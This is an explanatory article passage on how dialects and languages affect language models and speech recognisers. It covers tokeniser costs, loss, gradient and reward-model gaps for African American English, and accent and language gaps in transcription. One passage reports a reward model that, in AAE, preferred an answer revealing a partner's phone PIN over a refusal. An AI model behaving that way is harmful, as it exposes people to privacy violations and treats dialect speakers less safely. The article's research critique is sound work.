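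Abdullah and Orji asked ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, to judge each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes across more than half a million scored judgements. Speech has long affected people's access to housing. In telephone experiments from the late 1990s onwards, US landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about their income.

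The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's output would not catch this kind of bias. The method can therefore detect small differences, but the harm they cause is harder to estimate. If the probability of "reliable" fell from 3 to 2 per cent, a chatbot might write the same reply as before, but a program that ranked rental applicants by those probabilities could place one below another.

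Abdullah also told Smith that any difference had to come from the dialect, because the sentences meant the same thing. This is true only in a broad sense, since a dialect differs from the standard in spelling, in how common it is and in its social associations. To test the effect of spelling, Bui and colleagues added artificial errors to Standard German. The models still judged dialect writers more harshly than writers of Standard German with errors, so odd spelling can't be the whole explanation.

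The language of the prompt might also contribute. Causal Map's *Hofmann et al* (2024), a blog post whose writer says they are not an expert in the field, notes that Hofmann and colleagues wrote their questions in SAE and varied only the quoted speech. The switch from SAE to AAE may have its own associations, since text that quotes AAE inside standard English might often come from crime stories. The post imagines a model that rates Russian speakers lower when prompted in Polish and Polish speakers lower when prompted in Russian. Those results would reflect the switch between languages rather than a fixed opinion of either group.

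The post reports no experiment, but writing the whole prompt in AAE would be an easy way to test the idea. Even if the idea is right, it would change the explanation for the harm more than the harm itself. A company that screens tenants or job applicants will probably write its instructions in standard English, so the prompt would still switch dialects when an applicant writes in AAE.

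## Where inside the model the gap arises

If a model's parameters are public, researchers can compare how it processes paired questions as well as how it answers them. They can examine how the tokeniser splits each version of a question, how well the model predicts that version, and what internal values the model computes from it. Yang did this for African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) with open models from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families.

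Yang first repeated the reasoning test on a corrected version of the problems that Lin and colleagues had commissioned. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 per cent of them in SAE and 88.0 per cent in AAE. Across eight models, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Yang changed the question format, so these gaps aren't directly comparable with the 11.6 points that GPT-4o lost in 2024.

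Yang also checked that paired texts have roughly the same meaning, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Translations of the SAE tweets into six languages scored between 0.53 and 0.87. This check rules out large differences in meaning, but it would hardly detect a small one, such as the difference between "encode the answer" and "wrap it up".

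### Tokens per word in English dialects

The AAE tweets took 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE rewrites, averaged over seven tokenisers from GPT-2's to GPT-5's. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser uses about 1.22 tokens per English word, so AAE takes around 6 per cent more tokens. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different kinds of text.

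In a second dataset, a program used grammatical rules to convert SAE passages into five other varieties. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano versions typically needed more tokens than the originals, while the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer. The ranking of the dialects by token count hardly varied between tokenisers, and Yang found no significant change in it over seven years of tokeniser development. Yang notes that the ranking loosely follows the average incomes of the groups that speak these varieties. Five dialects are too few to support much of a conclusion, and a grammatical rule that drops words can reduce the token count regardless of income.

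A low token count doesn't guarantee good answers. Pan and colleagues found that inserting features of Indian and Singaporean English into questions lowered performance, although Yang's versions of both dialects took fewer tokens than SAE. The token count affects what a user pays and how much text fits into a model, but accuracy needs a separate explanation.

### Token costs in other languages

Differences between languages are much larger. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Earlier work had looked at the price of using a model in Japanese, and *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended it to 21 more languages.

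Tokenisers have improved since then. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared ten tokenisers on translated sentences. Hindi took 7.51 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokeniser and 1.59 times as many with GPT-4o's. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, the ratio fell from 19.09 to 8.10.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured more recent tokenisers on translated news. The table shows the number of tokens in the translation for each token in the English original.

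| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Even French, which has a large share of the web's text, needed 31 to 58 per cent more tokens than English on the seven tokenisers that Serval tested. Script matters as well as the amount of text. Basque has under a million speakers but uses the Latin alphabet, and GPT-5's tokeniser handles it as efficiently as Hindi. By Somide's count, the same tokeniser uses 2.41 tokens per word for Bambara in Latin letters and 10.86 in N'Ko, a West African script.

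These ratios affect how much a model costs to use and how much text fits in its context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once. Serval calculates that French text filling a 128,000-token window would take only 81,000 to 98,000 tokens in English. Somide estimates that a chat service answering a million questions a month with GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic.

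The Amharic estimate is probably too high, because Somide multiplies tokens per word by the same number of words in each language, which makes Amharic cost 7.4 times as much as English. Churchill and Skiena counted the tokens in whole translated sentences and got a ratio of 5.91 with GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses. That ratio would lower the Amharic bill to about $1.08 million.

To test whether a language's share of a tokeniser's own training text causes these differences, Serval trained several tokenisers on 48 megabytes of European Parliament proceedings. Each had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and only the mix of French and English changed. French took about 1.82 times as many tokens as English when the training text contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of the text was French. Raising the French share from a quarter to three-quarters reduced the number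 of French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8 per cent.

This experiment is good evidence that a skewed corpus makes a tokeniser less efficient for the under-represented language. Serval is developing a French tokeniser, but the experiment did not depend on it. For AAE, a tokeniser that removed the whole difference would reduce the number of tokens by only about 5 per cent.

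### Splitting the text into single characters

Unusual splits could confuse a model even when they add few tokens. A model that usually sees "building" as one token may not connect it with the three pieces of "buildin'". To test this, Yang gave nine models the reasoning problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split into equally small pieces. The models' parameters and vocabularies stayed the same, since single characters are already tokens. If the usual splits caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk.

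The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, and the average change was not statistically significant. The way a tokeniser splits a question therefore does not fully explain the gap.

Yang also measured the models' uncertainty as they read each question. The entropy of a prediction is:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum covers every token that might come next. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when it treats all tokens as equally likely. Average entropy was higher on the AAE version in 93 per cent of pairs, with normal tokens and with single characters alike. The paper's introduction states that single characters narrow this gap, but its detailed results show no systematic narrowing across the models. The gap in the models' uncertainty about their answers did not shrink either.

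The test cannot completely rule out the tokeniser as a cause, because all nine models had learned from text split in the usual way. If AAE words were split awkwardly throughout pretraining, the models might have learned less about them, and changing the splits afterwards could not undo that. Ruling out the tokeniser would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them on single characters from the start.

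The dialect remained easy to detect inside the model with either kind of token. Just before each model answered, Yang recorded its hidden state, the list of internal values from which it computes the next token. A simple classifier then predicted from those values whether the question was in AAE or SAE. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time with normal tokens and between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of the time with single characters.

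This alone does no harm, because a model must track a user's dialect to reply in it. But accuracy this high means the two dialects' hidden states hardly overlap. In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, some groups with well-separated representations depended more on having training examples of their own, but many did not. What a model learns about answering SAE questions may therefore carry over only partly to AAE ones.

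### The loss on each dialect

Yang ran the same problems through nine base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained. All nine predicted the AAE versions less well, with a loss per token 0.47 to 0.66 higher. The average gap, 0.56, makes perplexity about 75 per cent higher. Lin and colleagues had found a similar difference in Llama 3.1.

The size of the gap depends on the type of text. In another of Yang's comparisons, the typical AAE version of a reasoning problem had 1.65 times the perplexity of its SAE version, while the ratio for tweets was 2.89. Reasoning problems are full of numbers, names and standard phrases that stay the same in both dialects, so their ratio may understate how unfamiliar everyday AAE is to a model.

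Perplexity per token can be misleading when tokenisers split two texts differently. In Yang's data, passages translated into Khmer had about a quarter of the perplexity of the English originals, which doesn't mean that the models knew Khmer better. A likely reason is that tokenisers break Khmer characters into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the first. The same effect would tend to hide a gap for AAE, because AAE also takes slightly more tokens per word.

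Of Yang's measurements, the loss gap is the most directly connected to the training corpus. Even a model that learned the proportions in a skewed corpus perfectly would predict AAE less well, at least until it had processed enough of a message to identify the dialect. The gap appears in base models, so it can arise without post-training. But a model can assign a sentence low probability and still interpret it correctly, so the loss gap does not measure how many wrong answers follow.

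### Comparing gradients

Yang also examined what each text would teach a model. The gradient of a text is the list of slopes of its loss with respect to every parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If *g* and *h* are the gradients of two texts, then:

similarity = (*g* · *h*) ÷ (|*g*| × |*h*|)

The similarity is 1 if the two texts would move the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. In plain gradient descent with very small steps, it also measures how much training on one text reduces the loss on the other. With a similarity of 0.35, a step on the first text lowers the second text's loss 35 per cent as much as an equally long step on the second text itself.

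The similarity between the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem averaged 0.35, compared with 0.57 between unrelated SAE problems. Yang concludes that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE documents. For comparison, Yang also damaged the SAE problems in several ways and compared each damaged version with its original.

| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity |
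|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem, random characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

The figure for unrelated problems is suspiciously high. A problem with a few typing errors scored as less similar to its own original than a completely different problem did. This suggests that the measure mostly reflects wording and layout, and the test problems share much of both. Yang put them all into a multiple-choice format. The planning problems share a sentence about the order of the steps, and the programming problems use the same placeholder for the function name. Yang does not say whether the unrelated pairs came from the same kind of problem.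 If they did, they would have even more wording in common.

The method comes from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), where the baseline was random pairs of educational web pages, which have little in common beyond being in English. Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients in weaker models reflected surface features such as language and capital letters. In stronger models, a page and its translation had more similar gradients than two unrelated pages. Yang's models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might treat the two dialects more alike.

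A better baseline for Yang's question would pair an AAE problem with a different SAE problem. If the similarity between those two were 0.20, for example, shared meaning would account for the remaining 0.15 of a matched pair's similarity. Without this comparison, the result cannot show that changing the dialect has a larger effect than changing the content.

A low similarity also doesn't mean that a text is hard to learn from. Kazdan and colleagues treat texts with very similar gradients as near-duplicates, which add little to a corpus. By that reasoning, a model has more to learn from an AAE text when its gradient differs from that of the SAE version. The similarity of 0.35 still suggests that training on SAE helps with AAE, but less than it helps with other SAE text in the same format. This fits the theory that the majority's text largely determines the direction of training.

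Gradient similarity also did not predict wrong answers. It averaged 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both dialects and 0.354 for the rest. Yang takes this as evidence that hard problems do not explain the low similarity. It also means the measure doesn't identify the problems on which AAE users get worse answers.

### What reward models prefer

Post-training could correct a gap left by pretraining or add to it, depending partly on how the reward model scores answers. Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem twice, once with the problem written in SAE and once in AAE. A reward model that ignored dialect would give both versions the same score.

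Eight of the ten reward models had a statistically significant average preference, five for Standard American English (SAE) and three for African American English (AAE). Across all ten models, programming problems scored higher in SAE, logic and planning problems scored higher in AAE, and mathematics showed no significant difference. All these effects were small. Two of the models, both from the research institute Ai2 and both with 8 billion parameters, preferred opposite dialects. One was built from a base version of Llama and the other from a post-trained version.

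These differences may have little effect on the chatbot. Post-training usually compares the scores of several answers to the same question. If a reward model scored every answer to an AAE question half a point lower, the best answer would still get the highest score, and the chatbot would learn the same thing.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". None of these is a sensible answer, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model treats a real conversation in AAE. Yang concludes only that a preference about whole texts cannot be traced to a dislike of particular words.

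A more useful test is whether a reward model can still pick the better of two answers when the text is in African American English (AAE). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and both answers into AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, was 7 at most, and was significant for 12 models.

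Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone, one reward model correctly preferred a refusal in SAE, but in AAE it preferred the answer that gave the number. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to behave less safely with AAE speakers.

Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data used to train these reward models and suggest that this partly explains the drop. Unnatural wording might also contribute. In an earlier study, AAE speakers gave texts respelled by the same rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Running the test on SAE answers with random spelling errors would help separate the two explanations.

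All 17 reward models scored the SAE answers higher than the versions converted to AAE, most of them by more than half a standard deviation. The preference was much less consistent on human-written pairs, mainly tweets, where six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two had no significant preference. Those texts had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's answers, so they are not an ideal test, but they make it doubtful that reward models score AAE lower in general.

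With the converted texts, reward models also gave higher scores to SAE answers when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply to AAE speakers in SAE. This may help explain the preference for SAE that Wu and colleagues found in post-trained models.

### From internal values to wrong answers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes new internal values from the previous layer's. Yang compared these values for paired texts at every layer of the models. The values for the AAE and SAE versions differed at first, became much more alike in the middle layers and moved apart again near the end, where the model prepares to predict the next token. Translations and texts with typing errors followed the same pattern. By the last layer, the AAE versions were closer to the SAE originals than almost any of the translations or texts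 with typing errors were.

Accuracy followed a different pattern from the internal values. AAE lowered the models' scores on the reasoning problems by 3.09 points, while typing errors and translations lowered them by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Similar internal values therefore did not guarantee similar answers. Yang averaged the values over the whole text, which could hide a difference in one crucial phrase.

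The comparison with damaged text also suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the gap. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters in the reasoning problems roughly doubled their perplexity, a larger increase than rewriting them in AAE caused, but reduced the models' accuracy less. Lin and colleagues had found something similar with misspelled questions and larger models. One possible reason is that models can often reconstruct a damaged word, such as "calculte" for "calculate", but cannot use spelling to work out an AAE phrase they do not know. Yang's test does not rule out that some of the AAE versions are vaguer than the originals.

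The small losses for translated text are surprising, because Yang's translations included Khmer and Yoruba and the models were small. Burkert and colleagues found that models handle low-resource languages much less well than English, so we would expect a larger drop. A test whose results barely change when the text switches to such languages may not measure the effect of a dialect well.

Wu and colleagues used causal tracing, which intervenes in a model's layers to find those that affect a particular behaviour. They then changed the internal values in those layers to steer the models towards AAE as they ran, without further training. After an AAE passage, the steered models matched the dialect better, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative. The alternatives included prompt instructions and additional training. The models remained largely fluent in SAE.

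This experiment changed the models, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between internal values and behaviour. But it concerns which dialect a model expects or writes, and improving that may not make its answers more correct. Wu and colleagues also found that multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody", were among the strongest triggers of the preference for SAE. Deas and colleagues had found that multiple negatives were among the most frequent AAE features in C4 before blocklist filtering. A feature's rarity compared with the rest of AAE evidently does not determine how strongly it triggers this preference.

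### When in training the gap appears

Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, from the tokeniser to the final answer. The measurements show a difference between the dialects at each stage, but they are in different units, so they cannot be added together. Nobody knows how much of GPT-5.5's 3.09-point loss comes from 0.07 additional tokens per word, or from a reward model that scores SAE higher in programming problems. Some of the differences may not affect accuracy.

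A weakness can also carry over from one training stage to the next. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it can already handle AAE poorly before training on human preferences begins. Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their results can't show how much of the gap came from pretraining and how much from the preference data.

Yang's internal measurements cover small open models, all with at most 12 billion parameters except for some of the reward models. GPT-5.5 shows the same kind of accuracy gap, but outsiders cannot inspect its loss, gradients or hidden states. Its training data or post-training may have changed both the size of the gap and its cause.

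Researchers could test when the accuracy gap opens, and whether post-training widens or narrows it, without training a new model. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining and after each step of post-training, and researchers could give every copy the same paired questions.

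## Speech recognisers and chatbots in use

The products people use combine a model with search, filters and other software that outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers can still collect a product's output and compare how well it serves different groups. This is easiest with speech recognisers, because a person can transcribe the same recording and count the differences:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

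If someone says ten words and the transcript has one wrong word, one missing and one added, the word error rate is 30 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent when a recogniser writes many words that nobody said.

### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They chose 2,141 clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. The error rate was above 50 per cent, which could make a transcript useless, for 23 per cent of the Black speakers'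 clips and 1.6 per cent of the white speakers' clips.

The errors followed dialect more closely than race. A linguist counted features of African American English (AAE) in 150 of the Black speakers' clips and divided each count by the number of words to get a density. One 13-word sentence, which ended "it done changed name", had five features, a density of 0.38. In Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, the average density was 0.19 and the median error rate was 38 per cent. In Washington, DC, the figures were 0.088 and 31 per cent, and in Rochester, New York, 0.047 and 20 per cent. The Rochester error rate was close to the 18 per cent for white speakers in Sacramento, California.

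Recognisers of that period usually had an acoustic model, which learned from recordings how words sound, and a language model, which learned from text which words tend to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which was failing. Missing vocabulary could not explain the gap, because the recognisers' own transcripts contained 98 to 99 per cent of the words each group used. The researchers could not inspect the commercial language models, so they tested public ones instead, including GPT-2. Its average perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were easier to predict.

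Koenecke and colleagues then found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Error rates on these phrases averaged about 19 per cent for Black speakers and 10 per cent for white speakers. The words were the same, so the difference had to come from the sound. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because the models had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

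The identical phrases are good evidence that pronunciation alone can double the errors, but they show little about grammar, because phrases that both groups use contain little that is specific to AAE. The perplexity test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Black speakers used fewer different words, which makes text easier to predict, and GPT-2 did have trouble with AAE grammar when the researchers isolated it. Its perplexity was 305 on "he a pastor", compared with 67 on "he's a pastor". The average clip contained 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar, so these interviews provide little evidence about grammar either way.

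Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers to test the effects of one pronunciation feature and one grammatical feature. Dropping a consonant at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", mostly harmed the transcription of that word. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. When a speaker did both, the effects added up but did not clearly make each other worse. Better acoustic models alone may therefore not close the accuracy gap.

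Koenecke and colleagues did not see or change any training data. Their comparison was also weaker because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, lists the gap between Black and white speakers as a risk that the five companies did not disclose before or after the Koenecke study.

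### Retests of the gap between Black and white speakers

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, which removed the regional difference. Error rates averaged 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for Black speakers, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 per cent for Chicano speakers. IBM's recogniser did equally well for Black and white speakers but had an error rate of 35 per cent for Chicano speakers.

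Although the paper appeared in 2025, the tests date from 2022. There were only four speakers in each group, and they read single words inside the phrase "write … today", which gives a recogniser almost no context for telling "caught" from "cot". Four people are too few to represent a group. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number needed:

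speakers per group = 2 × (*a* + *b*)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is how much error rates vary between speakers in the same group, and *a* and *b* depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed gap the researchers accept. With typical values of *a* and *b* and a σ of 15 percentage points, detecting a gap of 10 points requires about 35 speakers per group. Detecting a gap of 5 points, like the one between Black and white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, would require about 140 per group. Recording each person for longer does not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

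Herron and colleagues used a larger collection called Fair-speech, in which 593 people give commands to a smart speaker in their own words. They tested three recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper-medium. All three made more errors for Black speakers, even when the researchers compared groups that differed in only one respect. Black native speakers of English had higher error rates than every other group, including people who had learned English as a second language. Men had initially seemed to have about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had seemed to do worse than everyone else, but these effects disappeared in the controlled comparison. The men in the collection were far more likely than the women to be Black.

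*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests nine recognisers on the same collection. The gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for all of them except Whisper-large-v3. The table compares Whisper-large-v3 with the recogniser that made the fewest errors and with the two earlier studies.

| Study | Speech | Recogniser | Black speakers (%) | White speakers (%) | Ratio |
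|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | Average of five | 35 | 19 | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues | Single words | Average of four | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* | Commands | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* | Commands | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The fall from 35 to 8.5 per cent overstates the progress, because short commands are easier to transcribe than interviews. The last two rows can be compared fairly, and they show why a ratio of error rates is a poor guide on its own. Qwen3-1.7B has the widest relative gap, yet a Black user would get fewer errors from it than from Whisper-large-v3. Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are close mainly because it makes more than three times as many errors as Qwen for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 also did worse on Indian accents than a smaller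 version of Whisper, because it added words that nobody had said.

Overall error rates have fallen, but the gap remains in most of the recognisers tested in 2026. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the additional errors caused by each AAE feature.

### Accents in English

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether the gap in error rates between accents has narrowed over time. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. For each collection, they compared the error rate for a standard American or British accent with that for the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little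 Prince*. The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two collections. In one of those, it then began to widen again, and the newest recogniser's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

Some newer recognisers were much worse than earlier ones on particular accents. Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. MMS did best with very short recordings of endangered languages in Liang's experiments, but training a recogniser on more languages does not necessarily help it recognise more English accents.

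Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. The technical reports for these recognisers list 61 evaluations in English, but only 12 used a collection designed to include different accents. A developer who tests only on mainstream American speech will notice if a new version gets worse at it, but could unknowingly release one that has become much worse for Nkore speakers.

The trend is less alarming for people who stay with one product. The 16 recognisers come from eight organisations with different aims, so a worse result from Meta does not mean that OpenAI's recogniser got worse for its users. The gap is also the largest possible because it uses the worst accent in each collection. None of the collections was designed to test AAE.

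Voice assistants now often answer speech directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measures how often two such models, from OpenAI and Google, answer spoken questions correctly.

| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 (%) | gemini-3.1-flash-live (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

Someone with a Mandarin accent gets a wrong answer from gpt-realtime-2 11.9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as someone with a General American accent, though the differences look small compared with the error rates of older recognisers.

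### Children, older people and atypical speech

According to Herron and colleagues, studies broadly agree that recognisers do worse for children but disagree about older adults. Children's voices are higher, their rhythm is less regular, and their grammar is still developing. *Back to Basics* (2026) adds that ageing can make a voice quieter, hoarser, shakier and slower. It tests recognisers on both groups only in English and Chinese, because good recordings of children and older people are scarce in other languages. A collection of recordings that is balanced across languages can therefore still leave out children and older people.

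*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) is a review of more than 400 studies of speech systems. They point out that a system has to decide who is speaking, and when that person has finished, before it can interpret the words. Developers often base these decisions on the length of pauses in ordinary adult conversation. A system may therefore cut off someone who pauses mid-sentence to find a word, and it may merge or drop children's voices. Voice assistants also often fail for people who stutter.

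These failures do not all have the same remedy. More recordings of people who stutter could help a recogniser learn their speech, but if the system stops listening after a pause of a set length, its developer has to change that length. Telephone equipment can also widen a gap, because it compresses speech to save capacity. Lin, Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that this compression degrades women's voices more than men's. If so, the recogniser receives a worse signal from women, whatever their share of the training recordings.

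The consequences of errors depend on how the system is used. In medical dictation, recognisers make more errors with accented speech, and a mistake can change a drug's name or dose. Voice checks at banks can lock out customers whose voices have changed with age or illness since they registered. Employers use automatic transcripts to score job interviews, but commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately. For these uses, the average error rate matters less than which words the system gets wrong.

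### Comparing one language with another

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, compares the number of web addresses in each language with the number of speakers. English accounts for nearly half of the addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have few relative to their number of speakers. The article concludes that AI models are often too inaccurate to be useful where information is hardest to get. It reports no model scores, so this conclusion depends on tests done elsewhere.

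Three Ghanaian languages are an extreme case. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares recognisers for a project on adolescent health. On Bible recordings, recognisers built for a single language had word error rates of 54 per cent in Twi, 61 per cent in Ewe and 75 per cent in Dagbani. Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3n had rates of 337, 216 and 344 per cent, so it wrote far more wrong words than the speakers had said. The newer Gemma 4 improved to about 99 per cent in Ewe and 98 per cent in Dagbani, but its transcripts in both languages were still useless.

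Each test had only 50 samples, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful. Even the specialised recognisers got more than half of the words wrong on the Bible recordings. A teenager who asked about contraception in Dagbani could not rely on any of these transcripts.

Commercial recognisers do much better in larger languages. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) gives results for Microsoft's Azure and Google's Chirp 3 on FLEURS, a common test in which native speakers read sentences aloud. The table includes the languages for which the paper counts errors by word.

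| Language | Azure (%) | Chirp 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Indonesian | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| Malay | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Filipino | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 19.5 | 14.2 |

The amount of web text in a language does not predict this order well. In Common Crawl, Arabic has 65 times as many pages as Tagalog, the language on which Filipino is based, yet both recognisers made more errors in Egyptian Arabic. The Arabic pages may mostly be in the formal written language, and a recogniser needs recordings as well as text. Arabic also attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the word that follows, so one small error can make a longer written word count as wrong. Accuracy also varies by developer. On the same Indonesian recordings, Azure made three times as many errors as Chirp 3.

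Comparisons between languages cannot isolate the effect of the training data, because many other things also differ. When a language has little text, its speakers tend to be poorer, its spelling less settled and its developers fewer, and many such languages use a script that tokenisers handle inefficiently. They also have worse tests. The specialised Dagbani recogniser had an error rate of 75 per cent on the Bible recordings but 56 per cent on recordings about health. That difference, within one language and one model, is larger than the difference between Vietnamese and Egyptian Arabic in Chirp 3.

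Comparing successive models on the same test avoids some of these problems, because the language and the test material stay the same. Burkert and colleagues used this method and found that the gap in written translation between large and small languages was narrowing. But the cause of such a trend is also unclear, since companies may have added text in the small languages, improved post-training or made the models larger.

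### Closeness to a well-resourced dialect

Comparing dialects of the same language keeps more things constant. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) tested translation programs on 30 dialects and speech recognisers on 33, in languages including Arabic, Spanish, Malay and Tamil. They looked for characteristics of a dialect that predicted how well the systems handled it. They measured similarity in vocabulary by comparing the dialects' word-frequency rankings, and similarity in sound by comparing the vowels of Arabic and Spanish speakers.

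The table gives the correlations. A positive number means that dialects with more of the characteristic got better service.

| Characteristic of the dialect | English into dialect | Dialect into English | Speech, multilingual models | Speech, single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Similar vowels | not tested | not tested | 0.49 | 0.63 |
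| Number of speakers | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Total national income | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Income per person | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

Only similarity to the well-served variety consistently predicted how well a system handled a dialect. The number of speakers had no statistically significant effect, and income per person had opposite effects on translation and speech recognition. Kantharuban and colleagues explain that the systems had learned from little or no text in most of these dialects, so performance depended on how much a dialect resembled the variety in the training data.

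The amount of text available in a dialect does not fully explain how well language technology works for its speakers. If two dialects have equally little text, the technology can work much better for the one closer to the standard dialect. Skewed data still matter, because they determine which dialect the others have to resemble.

The correlations may be somewhat too high. The researchers compared each variety's vocabulary with that of the best-performing variety in the same language. If they included the best-performing variety itself, its perfect similarity to itself would automatically strengthen the correlation. The income figures describe whole countries, so they don't show the incomes of minorities within a country. The researchers also used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of text in each dialect, which they did not measure.

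Kantharuban and colleagues also trained two translation programs, OpusMT and NLLB, further on increasing amounts of text in Low German and in everyday spoken Malay. In Malay, OpusMT improved quickly while NLLB hardly improved. OpusMT got better at translating Low German into English but stayed poor at translating into Low German. A program can guess what a dialect word means from a related standard word, but it can't guess the dialect word itself.

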